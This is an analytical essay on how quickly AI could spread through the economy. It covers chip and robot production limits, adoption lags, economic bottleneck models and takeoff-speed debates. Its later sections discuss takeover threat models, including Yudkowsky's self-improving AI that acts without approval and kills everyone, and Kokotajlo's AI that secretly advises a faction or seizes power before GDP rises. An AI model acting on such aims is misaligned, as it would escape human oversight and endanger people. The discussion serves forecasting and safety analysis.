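Amodei's second reason for not ordering $10 trillion of computing power for mid-2027 was that nobody could produce it. If a chip earns back its price in twelve days, its owner can then afford another, but an advanced chip takes about three months to make, and a new chip factory takes years to build and equip.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, although companies were spending far less. Growth was faster then partly because 2023 was the first rush after ChatGPT, when Nvidia's new H100 was replacing weaker chips. Later spending also ran into shortages. Epoch AI found that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit.

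When supply cannot grow as fast as demand, some of the money invested only raises prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, reports sharp price rises for goods that data centres need, such as memory chips. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. High prices also encourage manufacturers to build more memory plants, but this adds supply only after a delay.

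Even the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for the power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* examined plans for five-gigawatt sites, which would each use about as much power as New York City. If the trend continued, the record would rise from one gigawatt to five in about two years. IFP, a think tank in Washington, doubted that the United States could build at the pace required. Power is the hardest part to speed up, since transmission lines cross other people's land and need many permits. Some developers have brought in their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

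Even a company with plenty of cash can have to wait for capacity. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering it.

It could take several years to build enough computing capacity to run AI workers for a whole economy. If ten million H100s, or their equivalent, were available when human-level AI arrived, and each could do one person's work around the clock, each chip would do the work of more than four full-time employees, who work about 2,000 hours a year. Together, the chips would do the work of about 44 million people. If capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match a billion workers after about three and a half years.

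At the current rate of growth in computing capacity, it would take only two and a half years longer to supply enough computing power if AI needed ten times as much per worker as assumed. Improvements in software and chip design could shorten this delay. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, a tenfold gap would close in a year and a half. A shortage of computing power could therefore hold back cognitive work for several years, but probably not for decades unless growth slowed sharply.

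### Robots and the record of wartime production

AI needs robots as well as chips to do physical work, and companies still make very few of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but buyers wanted most of the robots for research or publicity, so the trend is a poor guide to demand from employers. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was about 570,000 and took eight years to double.

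If robots could do most manual jobs, there would be a strong incentive to make more of them. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would therefore cut the cost to roughly $11,000. A robot that did 6,000 hours of work a year, worth $20 an hour, would repay its cost in ten months at $100,000 and in about five weeks at $11,000. Shulman also expects robots to pay for themselves in well under a year.

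Denain and Rivière collected cases from wars to see how quickly manufacturers can respond when demand suddenly becomes enormous. The table shows each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's, before and after the jump in demand.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
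| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock today would make production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots double every 10 to 16 months. That is extremely fast for manufacturing, but even a wartime government that could take over car factories did not increase output a hundredfold in a year. American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry.

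It is uncertain whether peacetime investors could do better. Robots that replaced most manual workers would be worth far more than any wartime product, so manufacturers could raise more money. They could not order a car company to stop making cars, but they could offer it more than it earned from cars. The computing build-out suggests that high profits can achieve about as much as a government order. The computing power of the chips sold each year is growing almost as fast as American fighter production did, although some of that growth comes from better chips rather than more chips.

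Denain and Rivière also estimate that a new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object and more than two years in most Western countries, where converting an existing car plant would take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require a large but manageable effort, with about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, perhaps 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

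The scarcest component is the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Even if no other industry used any, the world's annual output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, so manufacturers could expand production quickly if they had the orders.

Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for humanoid robots takes off at the end of 2027. In that case, factories could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

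That is still far fewer than the people who do physical work. Suppose manufacturers make 7.5 million humanoids in 2031 and double their output every year. Suppose also that none of the robots wear out and that each works three shifts, replacing three people. Even then, the robots would not do the work of a billion people until 2036, about nine years after demand took off. Simpler machines such as arms and drones could do some of the work sooner.

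All of these figures assume that human engineers and factory workers do the building. Capable robots could build factories and more robots, which would speed up production once the first few million robots exist. Shulman relies heavily on this feedback and also applies it to energy. The best solar panels in sunny deserts already return the energy used to make them within about eight months of operation. Faster expansion lengthens this payback time at first, because a new panel factory uses much of its energy before it makes a single panel. Shulman still expects AI to improve the technology enough for energy supply to double in about a month.

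Nothing in physics seems to rule this out, and Shulman points out that some bacteria double in half a day. But this estimate depends on inventions nobody has made yet, while the estimate for the first few million robots relies on existing factories and suppliers. Even if Shulman is right about the later stages, the economy would have to get through the slow early ones first.

### Steps that money can only overlap

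Money helps most when many things can be done at once. A rich investor can reorganise a thousand accounting practices at the same time, or build twenty robot factories instead of one. Money helps much less when each step has to wait for the result of the previous one.

Suppose an accounting practice needs two months to agree a contract with its AI supplier, four months to get enough computing power, six months to redesign its procedures and twelve months to see how well the new arrangement works over a full tax year. The total is two years. If the practice spends enough to halve the time for everything except the tax year, it saves six months. Even if it could do everything else overnight, it would still need a year.

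Investment can save more time by funding some steps before anyone knows whether they will be useful. Governments did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they paid companies to manufacture vaccines before the trials had finished. Doses of a vaccine that failed would have been worthless, but some vaccines succeeded, and people got them months earlier. The trials still had to run until enough volunteers had been exposed to the virus.

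The accounting practice could similarly clean up its records and redesign its procedures before human-level AI arrived. Electricity companies could build power stations for data centres that no one had ordered yet. Most of the lag would then be over by the day the AI was ready, but if it came a few years later than they expected, they would have bills to pay and no customers, which is the position Amodei wanted to avoid.

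## How much would slow adoption hold back growth?

An accounting practice that takes two years to reorganise around AI gets the benefits two years late. If the law also requires a licensed accountant to spend an hour on every tax return, each accountant can complete only eight returns in an eight-hour day, however fast the AI does everything else. A bottleneck like this caps the gains for as long as it lasts, whereas slow adoption only postpones them. If AI makes the economy's potential grow very fast, even slow adoption may hold growth back for only a few years, while a bottleneck could do so for much longer.

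### A half-life of twenty years

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, Cunningham imagines 100 million AI workers who can do everything people can, including physical work through robots, and whose number doubles every year. As in the earlier example of 100 million immigrants, output grows in proportion to the workforce only once capital has grown too. Cunningham expects capital to catch up quickly, so that potential output (what the economy could produce if it fully used existing technology) soon doubles about once a year.

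Cunningham assumes that if potential output stood still, actual output would take 20 years to close half of the gap between them, or about 3.5% of the remaining gap each year. Cunningham intends this as a very cautious reading of the historical record.

Let *P* be potential output, growing at a continuous rate *g*, and let *Y* be actual output, which rises each year by a share *k* of the gap *P* − *Y*. Here *g* is 0.69 and *k* is 0.035. Once *Y* grows as fast as *P*, its yearly increase *gY* must equal *k*(*P* − *Y*), so

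*Y* = *P* · *k* / (*k* + *g*)

With these numbers, the economy produces only one twenty-first of what it could, but potential output was at that level only 4.4 years earlier. The formula for this lag is ln(1 + *g*/*k*)/*g*.

If actual and potential output both start at 1, actual output is about 1.02 after one year, then 1.08, 1.24, 1.59 and 2.32 over the next four years. Growth reaches 46% in the fifth year and 64% in the sixth, and keeps rising towards 100%. Even with a half-life of twenty years, actual output lags potential output by less than five years.

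The lag is longer if potential output grows more slowly, as it probably would while factories and robots were scarce.

| Yearly growth of potential output | Lag once growth settles | Actual output as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 years | 5% |
| 30% | 8 years | 12% |
| 10% | 14 years | 27% |
| 2% | 23 years | 64% |

The same adoption habits can produce a lag of 4 years or 23 years, depending on how fast the technology improves. Faster improvement shortens the lag but leaves the economy further short of what it could produce.

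### What the calculation takes for granted

The assumption that the economy closes a fixed share of the gap each year is more optimistic than it looks, because the gap itself grows explosively. Adopters therefore gain more every year even if they don't adopt any faster.

We get the same numbers if we assume that about 3.5% of firms, picked at random, switch to the newest technology each year while the rest change nothing. After five years, 84% of firms still haven't switched. The other 16% produce on average nine times as much as before and account for 64% of national output. In the tenth year the economy adds 24 times its original output, although no more firms switch that year than in the first.

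The calculation adds up the output of all firms as if more of one thing could always make up for less of another. An accounting practice that could suddenly prepare nine times as many tax returns would run out of clients, because the number of taxpayers would not have changed. It might offer better advice or something new, and other industries have more room to grow. But many firms that adopt AI quickly would still need buildings, deliveries, permits and decisions from slower ones.

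### If half the work stays the same

Economists measure how well one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between two kinds of work is 0.5 and the price of one falls by 10% relative to the other, people use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. If the elasticity is below one, every kind of work is essential because no amount of another kind can fully replace it.

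Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and people keep the other half. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*h*)

where *a* is the amount of work AI does on its half and *h* is the amount people do on theirs. If both start at 1, output is 1. When AI does ten times as much, output rises to 1.82, and when it does a hundred times as much, output is 1.98. However good AI becomes, it can only shrink the first term to zero, so output can at most double.

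The automated half starts with 50% of all spending, but its share falls to 9% when AI does ten times as much and to 1% when it does a hundred times as much. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which some work becomes cheap and most of the money goes to the rest. An industry can therefore improve enormously while adding little to GDP growth.

For any share *s* of the economy that AI makes unlimited, and any elasticity *σ* below one, output can rise at most by a factor of

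(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

In this formula, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the human half of the work, *h* would double and output could quadruple. The economist Matt Clancy makes the same point with a stricter example in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu. He supposes that inventing things requires every task on a long list, with no substitution between them. Automating half the tasks then doesn't speed up invention if the displaced workers stay home, but doubles its speed if they retrain for the other half.

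The next table shows the most that output can rise when AI becomes infinitely good at half of the tasks.

| Elasticity | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

A lot therefore depends on a number that economists have not agreed on. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and acknowledge that published estimates fall both above and below one.

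Retraining also takes time, so slow adjustment can make a bottleneck worse. An accountant cannot become an electrician in a month, and until enough people have changed occupations, the middle column describes the economy better than the last one.

### Adoption along an S-curve

The number of people who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, applies this to the tasks that AI is able to do. The share of them that firms have actually automated by year *t* is

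*d*(*t*) = *D* / (1 + e^(−*κ*(*t* − *m*)))

where *D* is the ceiling, *κ* is the speed of adoption and *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half of the ceiling. In Chen's central case, AI can eventually do 60% of all tasks, and firms automate 80% of those. That leaves slightly more than half of all tasks to people.

Suppose firms can hand AI at most half of all tasks, reach half that ceiling in year 10, and make most of the change between years 5 and 15. Assume AI is infinitely good at every task it takes over and the elasticity is 0.5. Output, as a multiple of its starting level, then compares with Cunningham's example as follows.

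| Year | Cunningham's half-life | S-curve, displaced workers idle | S-curve, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 49 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 1,561 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 49,933 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Even in the last column, the economy grows by about 13% a year between years 10 and 15, but then growth nearly stops.

The share of tasks that firms eventually automate matters far more than how quickly they automate them. If firms automated along the same curve towards 100% of tasks, and displaced workers kept moving to the remaining tasks, output would be about 100 times its starting level in year 15. That figure assumes unlimited machines, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows that two people who agree on how fast firms adopt AI can disagree enormously about growth just because one thinks some work will always need a person.

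### How economists use weak links

Tyler Cowen applies the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model to slow institutions. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, 2026). In the model, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, only 35% of the products work. If AI makes nine of the steps perfect, 90% work, and the remaining failures all come from the step that people still do.

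Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the term "weak links" for steps that limit output even when other steps improve greatly. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody must still decide what to calculate. Growth accelerates a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

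Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Machines became much better at their old tasks, but most of the growth came from giving them new ones. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated when, a step they call heroic, and their results are sensitive to its answers. They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but that figure drops to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply.

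In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the work. In that case, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

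In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep some forever. When AI does remove a long-standing bottleneck, output can rise abruptly. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, output reached only 1.98 when AI did a hundred times as much work on half of the tasks. If AI then did a hundred times as much on the other half too, output would jump to 100. Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate, expects such spurts as AI takes over the last tasks.

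Besiroglu also argues that AI could raise output ten- or a hundredfold while people still did a quarter of the tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula limits the increase to fourfold if displaced workers stay idle and sixteenfold if they all move into the remaining quarter. A hundredfold increase would require tasks to be easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti think. Clancy replies that machines have taken over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation, and displaced workers moved to other jobs, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing AI down in the same way.

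The history is weaker evidence if AI can learn new tasks much faster than engineers could build machines for them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines generally, whereas investors would aim research at the bottlenecks because they would profit most there. Coey also suggests treating digital workers as a separate input that investment can multiply, since slow growth in human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor responds to a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper whose fastest scenario had growth of 13% in 2040, and expects at least 30%, mostly because automation would come sooner.

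The working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, which Anthropic's research institute published, makes slow adoption an explicit input to its model. Users choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks and how much they gain from it. The paper covers only cognitive work and stops at 2030. If AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. In two milder scenarios, GDP is 8.3% and 1.6% higher.

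This model probably overstates the importance of slow adopters. Korinek and colleagues treat a contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a lawyer as poor substitutes, with the same elasticity of substitution (0.5) as two different kinds of work. In the model, every law firm that hasn't adopted AI is therefore a small bottleneck for the whole economy. In practice, clients can often switch to a firm that uses AI, so slow adoption within an industry mostly just delays growth. It becomes a bottleneck when people can't switch, as with a court or a tax office.

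### If AI could do every task

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that output needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, running logistics and doing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it. Restrepo suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

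Restrepo then assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under those assumptions, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose AI did all the research and people made all the deliveries. Research would keep expanding while deliveries stayed the same, so extra research would become less and less useful. At some point the owners of the computers would earn more by using some of them to make deliveries. Once AI is doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power, or faster if AI also improves technology.

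This removes the permanent cap, but we learn little from it about the delay. In Restrepo's model, firms automate a task either as soon as AI can do it or as soon as there is enough computing power to make that worthwhile. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, note that wages adjust smoothly if computing power is the constraint and abruptly if AI's abilities are. The model does not include cases where AI can do a task and there is enough computing power, but a licensing board has yet to allow it.

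A law that reserves a task for people would also violate Restrepo's assumption that AI can do everything. Its effect on growth would depend on the task. Even if judges remain human and slow, the economy might be able to grow without many more judgments. But if a power station can't open until a judge has heard the objections to it, the judge's time is a bottleneck.

Cunningham thinks such bottlenecks would show only that human-level AI had not arrived. Carl Shulman reaches a similar view by asking which inputs could double quickly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says the constraint would have to be physical machines rather than skills and staff, because software can be copied. He adds that Tesla and Amazon grew by 30% or 50% a year while they still had to hire and train people and build factories and warehouses. Rob Wiblin objects that a single company can draw workers and equipment from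 the rest of the economy, but the whole economy cannot. Shulman answers that Tesla became a large part of world demand for its kind of battery, so somebody had to build much of that capacity from scratch.

I find this reply hard to escape if AI can do physical work and people let it. The untouched half of the formula would then include only work that the law reserves for humans or that customers prefer humans to do. Shulman expects competition between countries to wear down the legal restrictions. The reply fails for an AI limited to cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour earns about a third of GDP, and that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. That assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At 0.5, the gain would be 50%. Either gain would be huge, but it would happen only once until robots could do the remaining work.

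### The same lag in a faster world

A delay that hardly affects the leading economy could matter a great deal to the economies behind it. If a country follows the leader's path ten years late and the leader grows by 2% a year, the lag makes the follower's income 18% lower than the leader's. If the leader grows by 18% a year, the same lag makes it 81% lower.

The blog ChatGDP, whose author makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, models what happens if those countries adopt AI later than rich ones. In this model, the share of tasks that machines do in rich economies rises along an S-curve over 15 years, until machines do everything and growth reaches 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The comparison covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income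 countries other than China.

Poor countries would automate later than rich ones largely because their wages are lower. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates and have less reliable electricity. If these differences make machines ten times as expensive relative to workers as they are in a rich country, and the cost of machines halves every three years, a poor country would automate about ten years later. A tenfold fall in cost takes a little over three halvings.

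Faster progress in machines would therefore shorten the lag, as it does in Cunningham's example. If their cost halved every eighteen months, the lag would be five years. But the leader would probably grow faster too, so the income gap need not be smaller.

Several of the model's assumptions widen the gap. It uses an elasticity of one, so no bottlenecks slow the leader. If they held the leader to 5% growth, a ten-year lag would cost the follower 39% of its income instead of 81%. The model also leaves out trade, and AI might itself shorten the lag, for example by doing the work of the chemical engineers that a Nigerian factory cannot find. On the other hand, the model assumes that every poor country eventually completes the same transition, and many have not completed the earlier ones. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, added that countries used to catch up by starting with low-wage manufacturing,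 work that robots would take over.

The author concedes that the result depends on robots being able to do physical work. If AI could do only office work, poorer countries could specialise in making things that still needed human hands, and their low wages would be an advantage again.

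## How do models of AI takeoff treat the speed of deployment?

Cunningham's half-life calculation covers how slowly firms could adopt AI that already matches people. Researchers who study AI takeoff focus more on the years before and after AI reaches that level, as it goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree about whether this would take decades, years or weeks, and much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about deployment.

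There are two kinds of takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how fast AI's abilities rise as they approach and pass human level. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effect on the world, for example on GDP, rises over the same period. If an accounting AI went from mediocre to superb in six months while accountants kept preparing tax returns by hand, capabilities takeoff would have been fast, but impact takeoff would not have begun.

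### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The research group AI Impacts contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

In a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so it would have to reach about $200 trillion a year before the one-year doubling began. AI adds to output only if people use it, so predicting a slow takeoff in this sense means predicting that weaker AI systems will spread through much of the economy within a few years.

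Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and almost as useful, so somebody will build it first and make a great deal of money from it. He accepted that firms were slow to deploy the AI of 2018, but expected them to deploy very powerful AI quickly and moderately powerful AI at a speed in between.

A slow takeoff could still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year. The table shows this example, with human output fixed at 1.

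| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, when AI produces as much as everyone on Earth. A little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. Even so, two years before year 0, the economy is only 11% larger than it would be without AI. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast.

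The table assumes that people use AI as soon as it can do the work. Suppose the law kept AI out of the economy until year 0 and then let it in all at once. Total output would stay at 1 until year −1 and reach 2 a year later, doubling in one year without first doubling over four years. AI's abilities would have developed exactly as in the table, but the takeoff would now count as fast under Christiano's definition. A delay in deployment that ends suddenly can therefore make the economic change more abrupt.

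### Yudkowsky's world of 5% growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects something like this, without the law ever opening the economy to AI. He told Christiano in a written exchange in 2021 that his main scenario has the economy growing by about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI abruptly kills everyone, so growth never reaches the levels in Christiano's definition.

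This view is partly about regulation. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. An AI that could drive perfectly would still need permission to use the roads. He argued that governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more housing but don't, so they would probably stop AI from building houses too.

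Yudkowsky also thinks that once developers find the core of general intelligence, they can scale it up quickly with more computing power, and the AI can then improve itself. In his view, useful but limited systems might exist for a while before that, but not long enough to get the approvals they need and change the whole economy. He thinks the self-improving AI would act without waiting for anyone's approval.

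Yudkowsky thus agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions would slow the diffusion of AI. They take this as a reason to expect gradual change, whereas he concludes that there would be no warning in GDP.

The regulatory half of the argument is more convincing, at least for a four-year doubling. Doubling output would require large gains in housing, medicine, transport and energy, where permits and licences matter most. But AI could still have a large effect in software, marketing or bookkeeping without bringing growth near 19% a year, so many possible outcomes lie between Christiano's scenario and a world in which little happens before the end. Whether AI has time to have that effect depends on the second half of the argument, which is a claim about capabilities that evidence about how firms adopt technology can't settle.

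### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a more general argument in *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates*. He thinks the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, is what matters for safety. Some AI abilities would cause growth after one delay, and others would cause a point of no return after another delay. A forecaster who uses the timing of growth to estimate the timing of the point of no return needs a reason to think that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

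AI could easily influence politics before it speeds up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI must be cheap enough to replace millions of workers, and companies must design products, test them and build factories. A single AI that cost $1 million a day to run could not do that, but a political faction might find it worth the price as a secret adviser. Growth might also stay low because rival superpowers kept their best systems for themselves instead of selling them.

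Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth did not clearly speed up until around 1850. People who watched for faster growth as the sign of European dominance would have noticed that dominance more than a century late. Kokotajlo warns against relying too heavily on the analogy, and the conquests took two centuries.

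He also describes two futures in which GDP misleads in opposite directions:

- In the first, deployment takes several years. Weaker AI is already very profitable, governments are alarmed and there are plenty of small accidents to learn from. But growth stays near 3% until a far more powerful AI exists, and then jumps to 300%. Christiano's definition calls this fast, although people had years of warning.
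- In the second, a government pools the country's computing power and suddenly creates a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents. Because it is so expensive and still faces restrictions, GDP doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's definition calls this slow, although the decisive event came with little warning.

Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by more direct signs than GDP, such as whether smaller failures come first, how many groups have advanced AI and how worried people are, though these are harder to measure. He also accepts that the point of no return could come years *after* growth speeds up.

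This is a good argument against using GDP as a warning sign, but GDP is still suited to measuring AI's effect on output. Predicting when wages and jobs will change still requires estimating how long deployment takes, regardless of when the point of no return comes.

### Davidson's model: from 20% of tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) tried to calculate how long takeoff would last. He measured takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

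Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. If an accountant earned $60,000 that year and spent a quarter of the time on tax returns, that adds $15,000 to the task's weight. Because the weights stay at their 2020 values, a task counts just as much after machines make it cheap. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's decisions about what to do next, but not the physical movements.

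Davidson counts a task as one AI can "readily" do if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and ways of working, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. Fully automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Bookkeeping would not yet count as a task AI can readily do if accounting practices needed three years of reorganisation before an AI could keep their clients' books. It would count if they needed six months, even if none of them made the changes.

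The definition therefore counts up to a year of the diffusion lag as part of capability. It excludes any legal ban and the time before firms make the change a priority. The case for decades of delay relies mostly on these two parts of the lag.

The model measures the difficulty of the remaining tasks in "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The estimate of takeoff then developed in four steps:

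1. If effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, a 10,000-fold increase takes 8 years.
2. A more careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years.
3. If AI does a growing share of AI research and of other work along the way, takeoff shortens to about 5 years.
4. When the uncertain inputs vary over wide ranges, the median is about 3 years.

The first two steps leave out any help from AI, as if developers built their systems only for demonstrations. The difference between 12 years and 5 therefore comes from putting AI to work before it reaches human level. Slower deployment would move the estimate back towards 12 years, especially if it also slowed the use of AI in research.

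Davidson's model ignores delays between developing an AI and deploying it. He used his judgement to adjust its results for such delays and for sudden jumps in ability, which widened their range in both directions.

| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Model | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
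| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

These figures date from 2023, when the model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. At the time, Davidson thought AI could not readily automate even 1% of tasks.

### When impact and capability come apart

Davidson also measured impact takeoff, the time it takes for annual world GDP growth to rise from 5% to 20%. World growth has recently been about 3%, and last exceeded 5% in 2006. At 20% a year the economy doubles in just under four years, so Davidson's measure ends at roughly the growth rate of Christiano's four-year doubling. Davidson's fuller *Takeoff speeds report* warns that the impact figures leave out various possible delays. The figures show how fast growth would accelerate if firms used AI wherever it was profitable.

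Even then, GDP could lag behind AI's abilities, because the model includes physical bottlenecks. If technology and the stock of buildings and machines stayed fixed, an unlimited supply of AI thinking would raise output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might therefore raise GDP by much less than tenfold.

AI's economic impact can take off more slowly or more quickly than its abilities. It takes off more slowly if abilities rise quickly while regulations, safety concerns and other obstacles take decades to give way. It can be the faster of the two if better AI also takes less time to deploy, so that the effects of several generations of AI arrive close together. In the extreme case, rules keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a hostile AI seizes power by force.

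Davidson weakly expected the impact of AI that does what people want to grow more slowly than its capabilities. Davidson's summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimates that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. Actual deployment might take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations that AI would replace would resist it, and people would be reluctant to hand over decisions even with good evidence that the AI is safe.

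These two figures give a rough diffusion lag. Suppose firms have put AI into 20% of tasks two years after it could readily do them. They would reach 95% ten years later, twelve years after AI could readily do the first 20%. Since AI could do all cognitive tasks by year three, the lag from human-level AI to nearly complete deployment would be nine years. This is much shorter than several decades, but long compared with the takeoff in capabilities. The ten-year figure is a judgement rather than an output of the model, and Davidson was not confident in it.

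Superhuman AI might get past obstacles to deployment itself, for instance by honestly persuading a regulator that it could cure diseases if more hospitals used it. Such persuasion would help where officials lack good evidence, but less where they are protecting accountants' jobs to win their votes.

### Adjustment costs in GATE

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI that does more tasks has more economic impact, which attracts more investment and pays for better AI. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, develops this loop further by combining a model of how computing power improves AI with a model of the whole economy. Its investors look ahead and divide resources between present consumption, computing and other capital.

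In GATE, adjustment costs slow the transition by making fast expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. In the usual textbook form, the extra cost rises with the square of the speed of expansion. If building one data centre in a year wastes $1 billion on overtime, rushed orders and idle equipment, building three in a year wastes $9 billion. Investors therefore spread the work over several years, even when returns are very high.

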